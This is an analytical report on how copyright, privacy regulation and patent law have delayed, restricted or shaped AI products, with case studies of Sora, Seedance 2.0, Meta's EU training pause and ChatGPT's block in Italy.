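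Baker argues that copyright owners who sue AI companies have in effect declared themselves suppliers of an essential component. The president could therefore order them to license their works for training to any AI company that works with the Defense Department. A single executive-branch body would set the price, replacing years of conflicting rulings that Baker expects to last into the 2030s. The order would work like a statutory licence but would not need a new statute. Baker prefers it to a bill in Congress, which he thinks would end in stalemate.

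Baker would also use the Act's rules against price-gouging to limit payment for pirated books. He estimates that an author loses about two dollars in royalties from one pirated download. At that price, the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost the company about $1 million instead of $1.5 billion. He justifies the cut by pointing to the damages that owners can otherwise threaten to seek, and cites estimates that Anthropic escaped $1 trillion in liability by settling. The statutory maximum for the books in the settlement is far lower, at $72 billion, but even that is enough to make a company settle a claim it might have won.

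The proposal may not survive a lawsuit. Another article in Lawfare describes the Act's wider powers as largely untested. The government used its allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but applying it to novels and newspaper archives would be new.

Gardner (2025), in *Does Trump Need Spider-Man to Win the A.I. War?*, expects copyright owners to sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. If a court valued each book at the $3,100 Anthropic paid, and the AI companies had paid $2 per book, the government could owe the difference.

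## Has copyright changed AI products, or held back the businesses that use them?

Copyright has affected what AI products will generate more than when they are released. The delays with known dates lasted two to twelve weeks, and companies imposed them without a court order. Few businesses cite copyright as a reason not to use AI, although the surveys are rough.

### Blocking and filtering

On 3 July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's ability to read live web pages, then a test feature for paying customers, because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a page when a user asked for it. The company said it wanted to do right by content owners. It restored the feature twelve weeks later, on 27 September. The shutdown delayed retrieval from the web but did not affect the training of the next model.

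Since then, companies have mostly kept their products on sale and added filters, programs that block a prompt or an answer that is too similar to a protected work. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, had already added one to its programming assistant Copilot in mid-2022. Customers who turned it on no longer saw suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. In January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its filters against reciting song lyrics and apply them to new models, in a deal with music publishers who were suing it.

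Filters cost little to run, but they also block lawful requests. Suppose a video service receives a million requests, of which 10,000 would infringe copyright. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 9,500 videos that infringe and 9,900 that don't. Some of those 9,900 would be parodies, which fair use often protects in the US.

Music generators gave up more than this. Udio ended downloads when it settled with Universal Music in October 2025, then gave users 48 hours to save the songs they had already made. Its planned licensed service would also keep songs inside the site. A podcaster who needed a theme tune could no longer get one from Udio and had to go elsewhere.

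### Sora and the Disney licence

OpenAI changed the rules of its video generator Sora three days after launching Sora 2, which came out on 30 September 2025 with an app for making and sharing short videos. OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies that protected characters could appear in videos unless their owners objected. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that owners could not ask for blanket protection and had to send a separate request for each character or video.

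On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in *Sora update #1* to give copyright owners finer control over their characters, including the right to keep them out of Sora altogether. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used, and warned that some unauthorised videos would still get through. PC Gamer described the new policy as opt-in, meaning Sora would not show a protected character until its owner agreed.

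Altman's post praised Japan's creative output, but Japanese companies still objected. CODA (2025), a trade body that fights piracy of Japanese films, anime and games abroad, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October, more than three weeks after the change. It said that much of what Sora 2 produced closely resembled Japanese works, and asked OpenAI not to train on its members' content without permission. It also argued that an opt-out does not fit Japanese law, which generally requires permission first. That requirement applies to putting a character in a video. Japan's exception usually allows training without permission, so CODA argued only that training may infringe when the model goes on to reproduce particular works.

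The change did not stop Sora from spreading at first. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), the app passed a million downloads within a week and a half of its launch, faster than ChatGPT had. Interest then fell, which MacRumors blames partly on a ban on showing celebrities without their consent. That ban protects people's likenesses, not copyright, but OpenAI restricted famous characters at around the same time, so it is unclear from the download figures which restriction mattered more to users.

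Disney's licence of December 2025 could have brought some of the characters back, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was to pay in warrants (rights to buy its shares) rather than cash. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that the companies had still not finalised the agreement. OpenAI could block a character within days, but had not finished getting permission to show the Disney characters after more than three months.

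Copyright was probably not why OpenAI closed Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to the large amount of computing power the app used when every leading AI company was short of it. In October 2025, Altman had complained that people were making many more videos than expected, often for very small audiences, and that OpenAI would have to find a way to earn money from them. The restrictions may have contributed by making the app less popular, since they applied for almost all of the seven months before it closed on 26 April 2026. Developers who had built Sora into their own products could use it until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

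In August 2026 Disney agreed to let TikTok users make short videos drawing on its films and shows (CBS News, 2026, *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*), some of which will appear on Disney's streaming service (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November it partnered with the software company Adobe to build generative models tailored to its films and characters (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Having its own models would let Disney use generative AI without letting the public generate its characters.

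### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. That day the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission on a massive scale, according to Screen Daily. Five studios then sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. Disney alleged that ByteDance had given the model a pirated library of Star Wars and Marvel characters. On 20 February the association sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

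ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 abroad in mid-March, according to LatestLY. On 14 March the technology news site The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that the company had put the launch on hold. Reuters could not verify the report (*ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes*, 2026). CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) adds that lawyers were looking for remaining legal problems, engineers were adding safeguards, and ByteDance had set no new date.

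The pause was short. *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), from ByteDance's video-editing service CapCut, lists when paying users in each region got the model.

| Where | Date in 2026 | Days after the Chinese launch |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries | By 25 March | 41 or fewer |
| More of Africa, South America and the Middle East | 25 March | 41 |
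| First European countries | 28 March | 44 |
| Japan | 31 March | 47 |
| US | 7 April | 54 |

Seedance 2.0 reached Europe about two weeks after the planned mid-March date and the US about three weeks after it. Legal risk could explain why the US came last, since the studios could most easily sue for large damages there. However, companies often launch in stages for other reasons, and ByteDance did not confirm why it had paused. Business customers may have waited longer. ByteDance's cloud division opened the model to them in more than 100 countries but left out the US, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

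The version released to foreign users was more restricted. It would not make videos from pictures of real faces and had filters to block protected works. It also put an invisible watermark in each video so ByteDance could trace it. The Decoder reports that business customers got a library of more than 10,000 invented people to use instead of real ones.

ByteDance then negotiated with the studios while development continued. On 31 July it released Seedance 2.5, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, up from 15 in the previous version (ByteDance, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). On 17 August it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Motion Picture Association (Chen, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, 2026). ByteDance committed to maintaining safeguards on its video and image models, including those inside TikTok and CapCut (Piracy Monitor,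 *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines*, 2026). Neither side's statement mentions payment, so the studios secured limits on the product but apparently no royalty.

### What businesses say is stopping them

British surveys give the most direct evidence on whether copyright holds back the businesses that use AI. The UK government used three of them in its 2026 assessment.

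| Survey | Who answered | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | Businesses of all kinds | About 1% said copyright-related legal risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI | Copyright appears only as a type of regulatory barrier |
| Public First, for Microsoft | Firms that already mine data, 19% of those surveyed | 39% named legal risks as a barrier to further use of AI | Covers legal risks of every kind |
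| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Businesses of all kinds | Lack of need and limited skills came first; 28% said regulation prevented adoption | Regulation includes data protection |

The 1% figure comes from two answers. In a group of 1,000 businesses, about 30 said regulation was a barrier to using AI, and 11 of those (37%) said copyright was part of it. The assessment gives the results but not the questions. A manager who avoids AI images for fear of a lawsuit might not think of that as "regulation", and her business would then be missing from the 11.

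A government department found that regulation held back 28% of businesses, about nine times the statistics office's 3%. The gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. If 37% of that larger group also had copyright in mind, the share would be about 10% of businesses instead of 1%. When the department asked businesses how much the barriers they faced mattered, ethical concerns ranked first, at 80%, and regulation second, at 72%. Yet in another British survey, 28% of businesses said regulation helped them adopt new technology, while 19% said it got in the way.

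The 39% applies only to the 19% of surveyed firms that mine data, so firms that mine data and worry about legal risks make up about 7% of all those surveyed. Their worries could be about privacy or contracts as much as copyright. Microsoft paid for the research and would benefit from looser rules. But the firms that mine data do the kind of copying that British law restricts, and 74% of them said they could not do without data from outside the company, so copyright plausibly matters more to them than to other firms.

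Most businesses that use AI never copy anything to train it. About 44% of British AI users buy ready-made software, and about 22% use AI developed in-house. A shop that subscribes to a chatbot leaves the training, and most of its legal risk, to the developer. But British copyright law is a real obstacle for firms in the 22% like the one in Leeds that adapts a model for surveyors.

Creative businesses know copyright law best, yet they use AI more than other firms do. In December 2025, 43% of British firms in the creative industries used AI, compared with 25% of all firms. They were also twice as likely to make pictures or video with it (24% against 12%). Software companies raise the creative average, but 39% of firms in film, television and photography also used AI. In music and the performing and visual arts, only 12% did. Lower use there could reflect legal fears, hostility to the technology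 or the nature of the work, since musicians have less use for a chatbot than advertising agencies do.

Surveys in other countries had similar results, but few cover copyright separately. In the US Census Bureau's survey of 2023–24, most firms with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to their business. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered AI why they rejected it, and they most often cite a lack of expertise. The answers they can choose from include unclear legal consequences and data protection, but not copyright. Japan's communications ministry reported in 2025 that companies' most common worry about generative AI was not knowing how to use it effectively. McKinsey's global survey, published in March 2025, covered intellectual property and found that more companies were managing the risk of infringement than a year earlier, but those companies were already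 using AI.

### Who pays when a customer is sued

Copyright infringement in the US does not require intent, so a company that prints an AI image closely resembling a photographer's work may owe damages even if nobody there had seen the photograph. AI suppliers responded by offering customers indemnities. Adobe offered one to business customers of its image generator Firefly in June 2023, and Microsoft followed in September, Google in October and OpenAI in November.

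An indemnity works like insurance. Suppose each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a claim that costs $500,000. The average cost is only $50 a year, but a single claim would bankrupt a small design studio. A supplier with a million customers can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $50 million, and can spread that cost over their subscriptions. It can also reduce claims by improving its filters, which customers cannot do. Copyright owners have so far aimed most of their AI lawsuits at developers rather than customers, so indemnities have probably cost suppliers little.

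The promises have conditions, and these leave out some of the customers most at risk:

- Customers must keep the supplier's filters and safety features switched on.
- OpenAI's terms exclude customers who knew, or should have known, that an answer was likely to infringe.
- They also exclude claims about material that the customer supplied without having the rights to it.
- Changing the output, or combining it with another company's product, can end the protection.
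- People on free plans usually get no indemnity, and neither do firms that download an open-weight model.

A marketing department that buys a standard service and uses it as intended is therefore well protected. The Leeds firm is not, because a claim over the reports it copied would concern its own data. An indemnity also pays only money, so if a court orders an advertiser to withdraw a campaign the week before Christmas, the supplier may cover the legal bill, but the advertiser still loses the campaign.

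### Who owns what the machine makes

Another problem for American businesses is that they may not own what AI makes for them. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system as its author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding in Thaler v. Perlmutter that the Copyright Act requires a human author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

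The decision is narrow because Thaler had told the Office that no human made the picture. The court did not rule on whether he could have been the picture's author by building and running the machine. Most people who use AI do contribute something, and in January 2025 the Copyright Office set out how it would treat them. In its view, a prompt alone does not make someone an author, because the user does not control how the system turns the words into a picture. A person can own what she adds, such as changes to the image or the selection and arrangement of several images. For a comic book illustrated with Midjourney, the Office protected the text and the layout but not the individual pictures. It also refused to register a picture made with at least 624 prompts, although a Beijing court protected one made with about 150.

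This rule does not deter every film studio. A film has a script, actors, directing and editing, so a competitor cannot copy it just because a machine drew the background of one scene. In July 2025 Netflix said it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, about ten times faster than with conventional effects. AI is much less useful to Netflix where it wants to own a single element, such as a character. Studios sell toys, games and sequels based on their characters, and a character designed entirely by a machine might belong to nobody. Netflix requires producers to get written approval before they use AI to generate main characters, though it has other reasons too, including its relations with actors. Disney and Adobe describe their planned models as "artist-led", an approach that would fit the copyright rule and also suit artists.

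Software firms have even less reason to hold back. Many run their programs on their own servers, where customers can't see or copy the code. Contracts and trade secrets protect much of the rest. Programmers also choose, test and rewrite what a model suggests, which may give them copyright in the result. The rule could do more harm to open-source software. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to publish the changes, and this condition is enforceable mainly because somebody owns the copyright. If a model wrote most of the program, a company could take it and ignore the condition.

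Since 1988, British copyright has covered computer-generated works with no human author, lasting 50 years from their creation. Firms that use AI should value this rule if owning what AI produces matters greatly to them. But in December 2024 the government consulted on abolishing it, partly because it was unclear whether many people used it.

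## Has privacy law delayed AI products?

Privacy regulators have delayed AI products for longer than copyright owners have. The copyright delays with known dates lasted at most twelve weeks, but Meta waited eleven months to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. These delays affected what Europeans could use but had little visible effect on how fast the models improved.

### Why a regulator can act so quickly

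The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, recognises six legal grounds for using personal data. One is consent, but a developer cannot ask the millions of people whose names and posts appear on the web pages it collects. Most developers therefore rely on another ground, "legitimate interest". A company that wants to train a Dutch chatbot on forum posts, for example, needs a lawful purpose and must show that less intrusive data would not work as well. It must then weigh its interest against those of the people who wrote the posts, taking into account whether they would have expected this use. The company makes this judgment itself, and a regulator may later disagree.

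Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground may object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The right to object belongs to the person the data is about, who may have no control over the website where it appears, whereas a copyright opt-out usually comes from the website's owner. As with copyrighted works, a developer can leave the data out before training but can't easily remove it afterwards.

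A copyright owner who wants to stop a product has to sue and persuade a judge to grant an injunction, which the music publishers failed to get against Anthropic. A privacy regulator can ban the use of data without a trial or proof that anyone lost money. Its order can also cover everyone in the country, whereas the Munich order against OpenAI concerned nine songs. A company can appeal, but it may have to suspend its service in the meantime.

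The Irish Data Protection Commission leads EU-wide privacy cases involving companies whose main EU office is in Ireland, such as Google and Meta. Other national regulators can still act alone in an emergency, for up to three months.

### The interruptions and how long they lasted

The table lists the main interruptions that regulators or companies have linked to privacy law or to European regulation generally. Where a company had set a date for its plan, the delay is measured from that date.

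| Product or activity | Interruption | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | 29 days | OpenAI added notices, objection forms and an age check |
| Google's chatbot Bard in the EU | Mid-June to 13 July 2023 | About a month | Google answered the Irish regulator's questions and changed its privacy controls |
| Meta's training on Europeans' posts | 26 June 2024 to 27 May 2025 | 11 months | Regulators agreed on general criteria and Meta added safeguards |
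| Meta's AI assistant in the EU | June 2024 to March 2025 | 9 months | Meta launched a version not trained on EU users' data |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, in the EU | From 25 September 2024 | At least 6 months | Meta kept the restriction in its Llama 4 licence of April 2025 |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy | From late January 2025 | No end date in the order | Accounts conflict |

### Italy and ChatGPT

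On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI's use of Italians' data. The regulator was also concerned that OpenAI had no legal ground for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access for users in Italy in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

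The Garante set its conditions for lifting the order on 11 April. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, let people object to the use of their data, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to rely on consent or legitimate interest, instead of its contract with users, as the legal ground for training. None of the conditions required it to retrain the model. OpenAI met or clarified them in 17 days, and the service returned two days before the deadline, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reports.

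In a 2023 paper, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the effect of Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. But in a later study of more than 36,000 users, they found a short-term rise in the output of less experienced programmers and slower routine work among experienced ones. The block's effect on adoption therefore seems to have been brief.

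The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI post a guarantee, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judge ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully, according to PPC Land (2026). The Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision, so the Garante no longer had the power to impose the fine.

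The block changed OpenAI's behaviour more in a month than the fine did in more than a year. Other fines also take a long time to collect. The privacy campaign group noyb, quoted by PPC Land, said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large technology companies. A company may reasonably worry more about a sudden block than a fine, and an Irish subsidiary lowers the risk of a block by giving the company one main regulator instead of as many as 30.

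### Bard arrives late

Google opened Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to users in the US and Britain on 21 March 2023. On 10 May it extended the service to 180 countries and territories, but not to the EU. It planned to launch there in mid-June. The Irish regulator said Google had not given it a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the launch. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, after Google had given users more information and more control over their data.

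Europeans waited 114 days longer than Americans for Bard, but the dispute with the regulator accounts for only about a month of the delay. Google may have held off until June because of privacy law too, though it could also have been adding languages. The July release made Bard available in more than 40 languages, and in Brazil as well as the EU.

Britain kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, yet it got Bard on the day it launched. The difference between Britain and the EU could come from how each regulator applied the law and how much Google feared each one, but not from the law's wording.

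### Meta's eleven months

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator that it wanted to train its language model on public posts by adults in Europe. It planned to let users opt out until 26 June, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. The regulator raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, for a common view on AI models. The board published its general criteria that December. Meta then revised its plans, and the regulator recommended further changes. Meta made its objection form easier to use, gave people longer notice, and added steps to remove identifying details from the data. It began training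 on 27 May 2025.

Nearly six of the eleven months had passed before the regulators agreed on criteria, and Meta took another five to meet them. Meta also paused in Britain, but announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead after changing its objection form. Britain's law is nearly identical and talks there took only three months, so much of the EU delay was probably due to the need for many regulators to agree.

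On 12 May, shortly before Meta's training began, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) applied for an injunction to stop it, according to the ruling the association published. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction eleven days later. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and did not need users' consent. They found that training required a large amount of data that nobody could reliably anonymise in full, and that users had been able to object. The ruling ended the urgent case, but the parties may still bring a full lawsuit.

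Hamburg's privacy commissioner had opened an emergency procedure that could have barred Meta from using Germans' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing, a law firm. He dropped it after the ruling. A developer can therefore satisfy its lead regulator and still face a sudden challenge from another regulator.

The delay did not hold back Meta's models in any obvious way. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025 while it was still waiting to train on Europeans' posts. In June 2024, Meta said it was not launching Meta AI in Europe because the assistant would serve Europeans poorly without those posts. But it launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it began training on them. The pause deprived Meta of some training data on local language and culture, but it evidently did not make a launch impossible.

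Companies now seem to leave time for regulators to review their plans. LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in March 2025 that it wanted to start training AI on European members' data in early November (*DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, 2025). Meta had given about three months' notice in 2024. LinkedIn had started using American members' data in 2024, so its European training was still delayed, but the longer notice hides the delay by avoiding a public pause.

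A product can stay available even when its developer stops using some data. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and in September promised never to use the posts it had collected between May and August, but Grok stayed available.

### The Llama models that Europeans could not use

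In July 2024, a month after pausing its training on European posts, Meta told Axios that it would not offer the EU its next multimodal Llama model, which would handle images as well as text. When Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September, its licence barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the image models. They could use the text-only models, and products that companies outside the EU had built with the image models.

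Meta blamed unpredictable regulation in general, but Axios reported that its real difficulty was privacy law, not the AI Act. The timing fits that report. However, Meta said it would release the model in Britain, which has a similar privacy law. It was also lobbying for looser rules, and that September it helped organise an open letter in which companies complained about Europe's inconsistent regulation. No regulator had ordered Meta to withhold the model, so its decision is weaker evidence about the law than the pause in training is.

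A European start-up that wanted software to read invoices or X-rays still had other options. That same month, the French developer Mistral released an open-weight model that could read images. Losing one good supplier to the restriction would have mattered more if no other had offered a similar model.

### DeepSeek's two days

On 28 January 2025, eight days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the R1 model that made it famous, the Garante asked it for information. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the regulator found that the website was still open to Italians and ordered DeepSeek to stop using their data at once. It did so partly because DeepSeek stored the data in China and had published its privacy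 policy only in English.

The order has no end date, and sources conflict on whether DeepSeek is still blocked. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), part of a database of trade restrictions, lists the block as in force. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, says DeepSeek returned after making changes and commitments on data protection. The website seems to have stayed accessible, since a journalist who checked it in January 2026 found a new warning in Italian, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

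DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so an Italian company can run them on its own computers without sending data to China. The order therefore hindered people who wanted the free app much more than businesses with technical staff.

### Delays with other causes

Italy's competition authority also investigated DeepSeek, but under consumer law, objecting that the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. The case ended after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The authority reached similar terms with Mistral and a smaller company, without imposing any fines, according to PPC Land. It did not take any of the chatbots offline.

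Competition law did delay Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in the EU. In June 2024 the company said it would hold the features back from iPhones there, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. The features reached American iPhones on 28 October 2024 and European ones five months later, on 31 March 2025. Europeans could already use them on Macs in English, and the Act's rules for Apple's operating systems covered the iPhone but not the Mac. That makes competition law a convincing cause, although Apple also needed time to add European languages.

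The Meta case involved both kinds of law. The consumer association argued that training on posts from both Facebook and Instagram broke the Digital Markets Act's ban on combining people's data across services without consent. Wojtas and Mecklenburg report in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA* that the Cologne court rejected this claim too.

Other late launches have no stated legal cause. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in the US and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024, ten months later. The first version of Sora came out in December 2024 and reached the EU and Britain at the end of February 2025. Privacy reviews may have contributed, but so may limited computing power, translation or a plan to start with the largest market.

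These unexplained cases make surveys hard to interpret. The trade-body survey in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays does not show which law was responsible or how long each delay lasted, so a week's delay counts as much as a year's. A start-up may launch late because a foreign company has withheld a model or because its own product needs a legal review, and these two causes call for different remedies. Many American developers would probably report delays too.

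### What happened to start-ups and apps after 2018

Economists studied the GDPR's effects on young technology firms before generative AI became popular. Their results are stronger evidence than the survey because they measure what firms and investors did.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding deals for EU and American start-ups from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The declines were largest for new firms and those that relied on data. These estimates assume that the gap between the two groups would have stayed about the same without the regulation.

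The study covers only about four months under the new rules, so some investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison would also double-count any money that investors moved from European start-ups to American ones.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. After the regulation took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. The drop in new apps matters more, because many of the apps that left had few users. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so halving the number of new ones also removes some future successes. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that users' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

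This study mainly compares the store before and after May 2018, because Europeans could download most apps and there was no obvious unaffected group. Any other change at Google in those months could explain part of the drop. The model includes users' losses from having fewer apps but leaves out their gains in privacy.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) tracks customers of a large cloud-computing company. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, EU firms came to store 26% less data than similar American firms and do 15% less computing. The researchers estimate that the regulation raised the cost of data by about 20% on average.

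For a leading AI developer, that increase would be small. If data made up 10% of its budget, a 20% rise in data costs would add 2% to the total, equivalent to about eight days of delay at the growth in computing power assumed earlier. But an app maker with five employees has no such budget, and the specialist AI products that small firms build are more like those apps than like frontier models. Privacy law may well affect these products most, especially in medicine, where the data is sensitive and firms can seldom replace it with public text. The studies ended before such products were common, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

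### Loosening the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data and AI laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The changes to the AI Act are now law, but the changes to the GDPR are not. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026.

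The Council's text, as described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), would add an article stating that companies may develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. People would keep the right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could appear in training data only incidentally, and a company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council refused. Still, data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a buyer who could not work out whom it described.

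Noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls this a ["digital expropriation"] of Europeans. In *AI* (2026) it argues that the text would in effect presume that AI companies' interests outweigh people's rights, even for chats and posts written decades ago. It expects American companies to gain most, because few European firms have as much data or money. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, because relying on legitimate interest already involves weighing both sides' interests, and that would remain. The disagreement matters a great deal for privacy but less for how quickly AI products are released, because developers already rely on legitimate interest and the Cologne court accepted it.

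Regulators spent months agreeing on criteria for Meta, and the change could have shortened that time. It would save less of the time Meta spent on objection forms and notices, because people would keep the right to object. Small firms might gain most from a clear rule, as they cannot afford long talks with a regulator. Yet the lawyer Lokke Moerel thinks the Commission's original proposals would ["create more issues than they simplify"], as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

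*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment more than AI training. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments. The Parliament and the Council can't start negotiating a final text until the Parliament has settled its position, so developers will work under the existing rules well into 2027.

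## Do patents and trade secrets slow AI, or steer it?

A patent owner could in principle stop an AI product as abruptly as a privacy regulator can, even if the developer worked out the method independently. So far there is no public record of a developer withdrawing or delaying a general-purpose model because of a patent claim. Trade secrets have probably affected the pace of AI more, because rivals have to rediscover methods that the first developer kept secret.

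Patents let an owner block others from using an AI method or charge them for it, which can slow its spread. Patents also reward invention, so denying them for some inventions made with AI could discourage companies from using AI in research, or change how they use it.

### Which methods a developer can patent

To get a patent, an inventor must show that the invention is new, not obvious to a skilled person in the field, and the kind of thing patents cover. The last requirement, eligibility, causes the most trouble for AI, because a model is essentially a long calculation and nobody can patent mathematics. US courts use a two-step test from the 2014 Supreme Court case Alice v. CLS Bank. A judge first decides whether the patent is directed to an abstract idea, such as a way of analysing information. If it is, the patent survives only if it adds an inventive concept, which means more than carrying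 out the idea on an ordinary computer.

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025. Recentive Analytics had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations in each city would show. The court held the patents invalid because they applied generic machine learning to a new setting without claiming a way to improve the machine learning itself, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). The judges added that improvements to the models may still be eligible for patents, as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

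In July 2026 the Federal Circuit rejected two Dental Monitoring patents on using deep learning to assess photographs of teeth, for example to see how well an orthodontic aligner fits. Some of the claims required training the system on more than a thousand images of teeth. Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, explain that the court considered such training incidental to machine learning and therefore not inventive. Doing a dentist's job faster did not make the claims patentable either.

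The US patent office has moved the other way. In September 2025, a panel led by its director, John Squires, reversed a finding that a training method from Google DeepMind was ineligible for a patent. A model that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, and DeepMind's method protects what the model learned from the first. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) tells the office's examiners to treat this as an improvement in how the model itself works. The panel also warned that excluding AI from patents altogether "jeopardizes America's leadership" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025). But DeepMind did not get its patent, because the office still considered the claims obvious, according to Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility*.

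US examiners may therefore grant patents that judges later strike down. A developer could probably defeat such a patent in court, but doing so may take years of expensive litigation.

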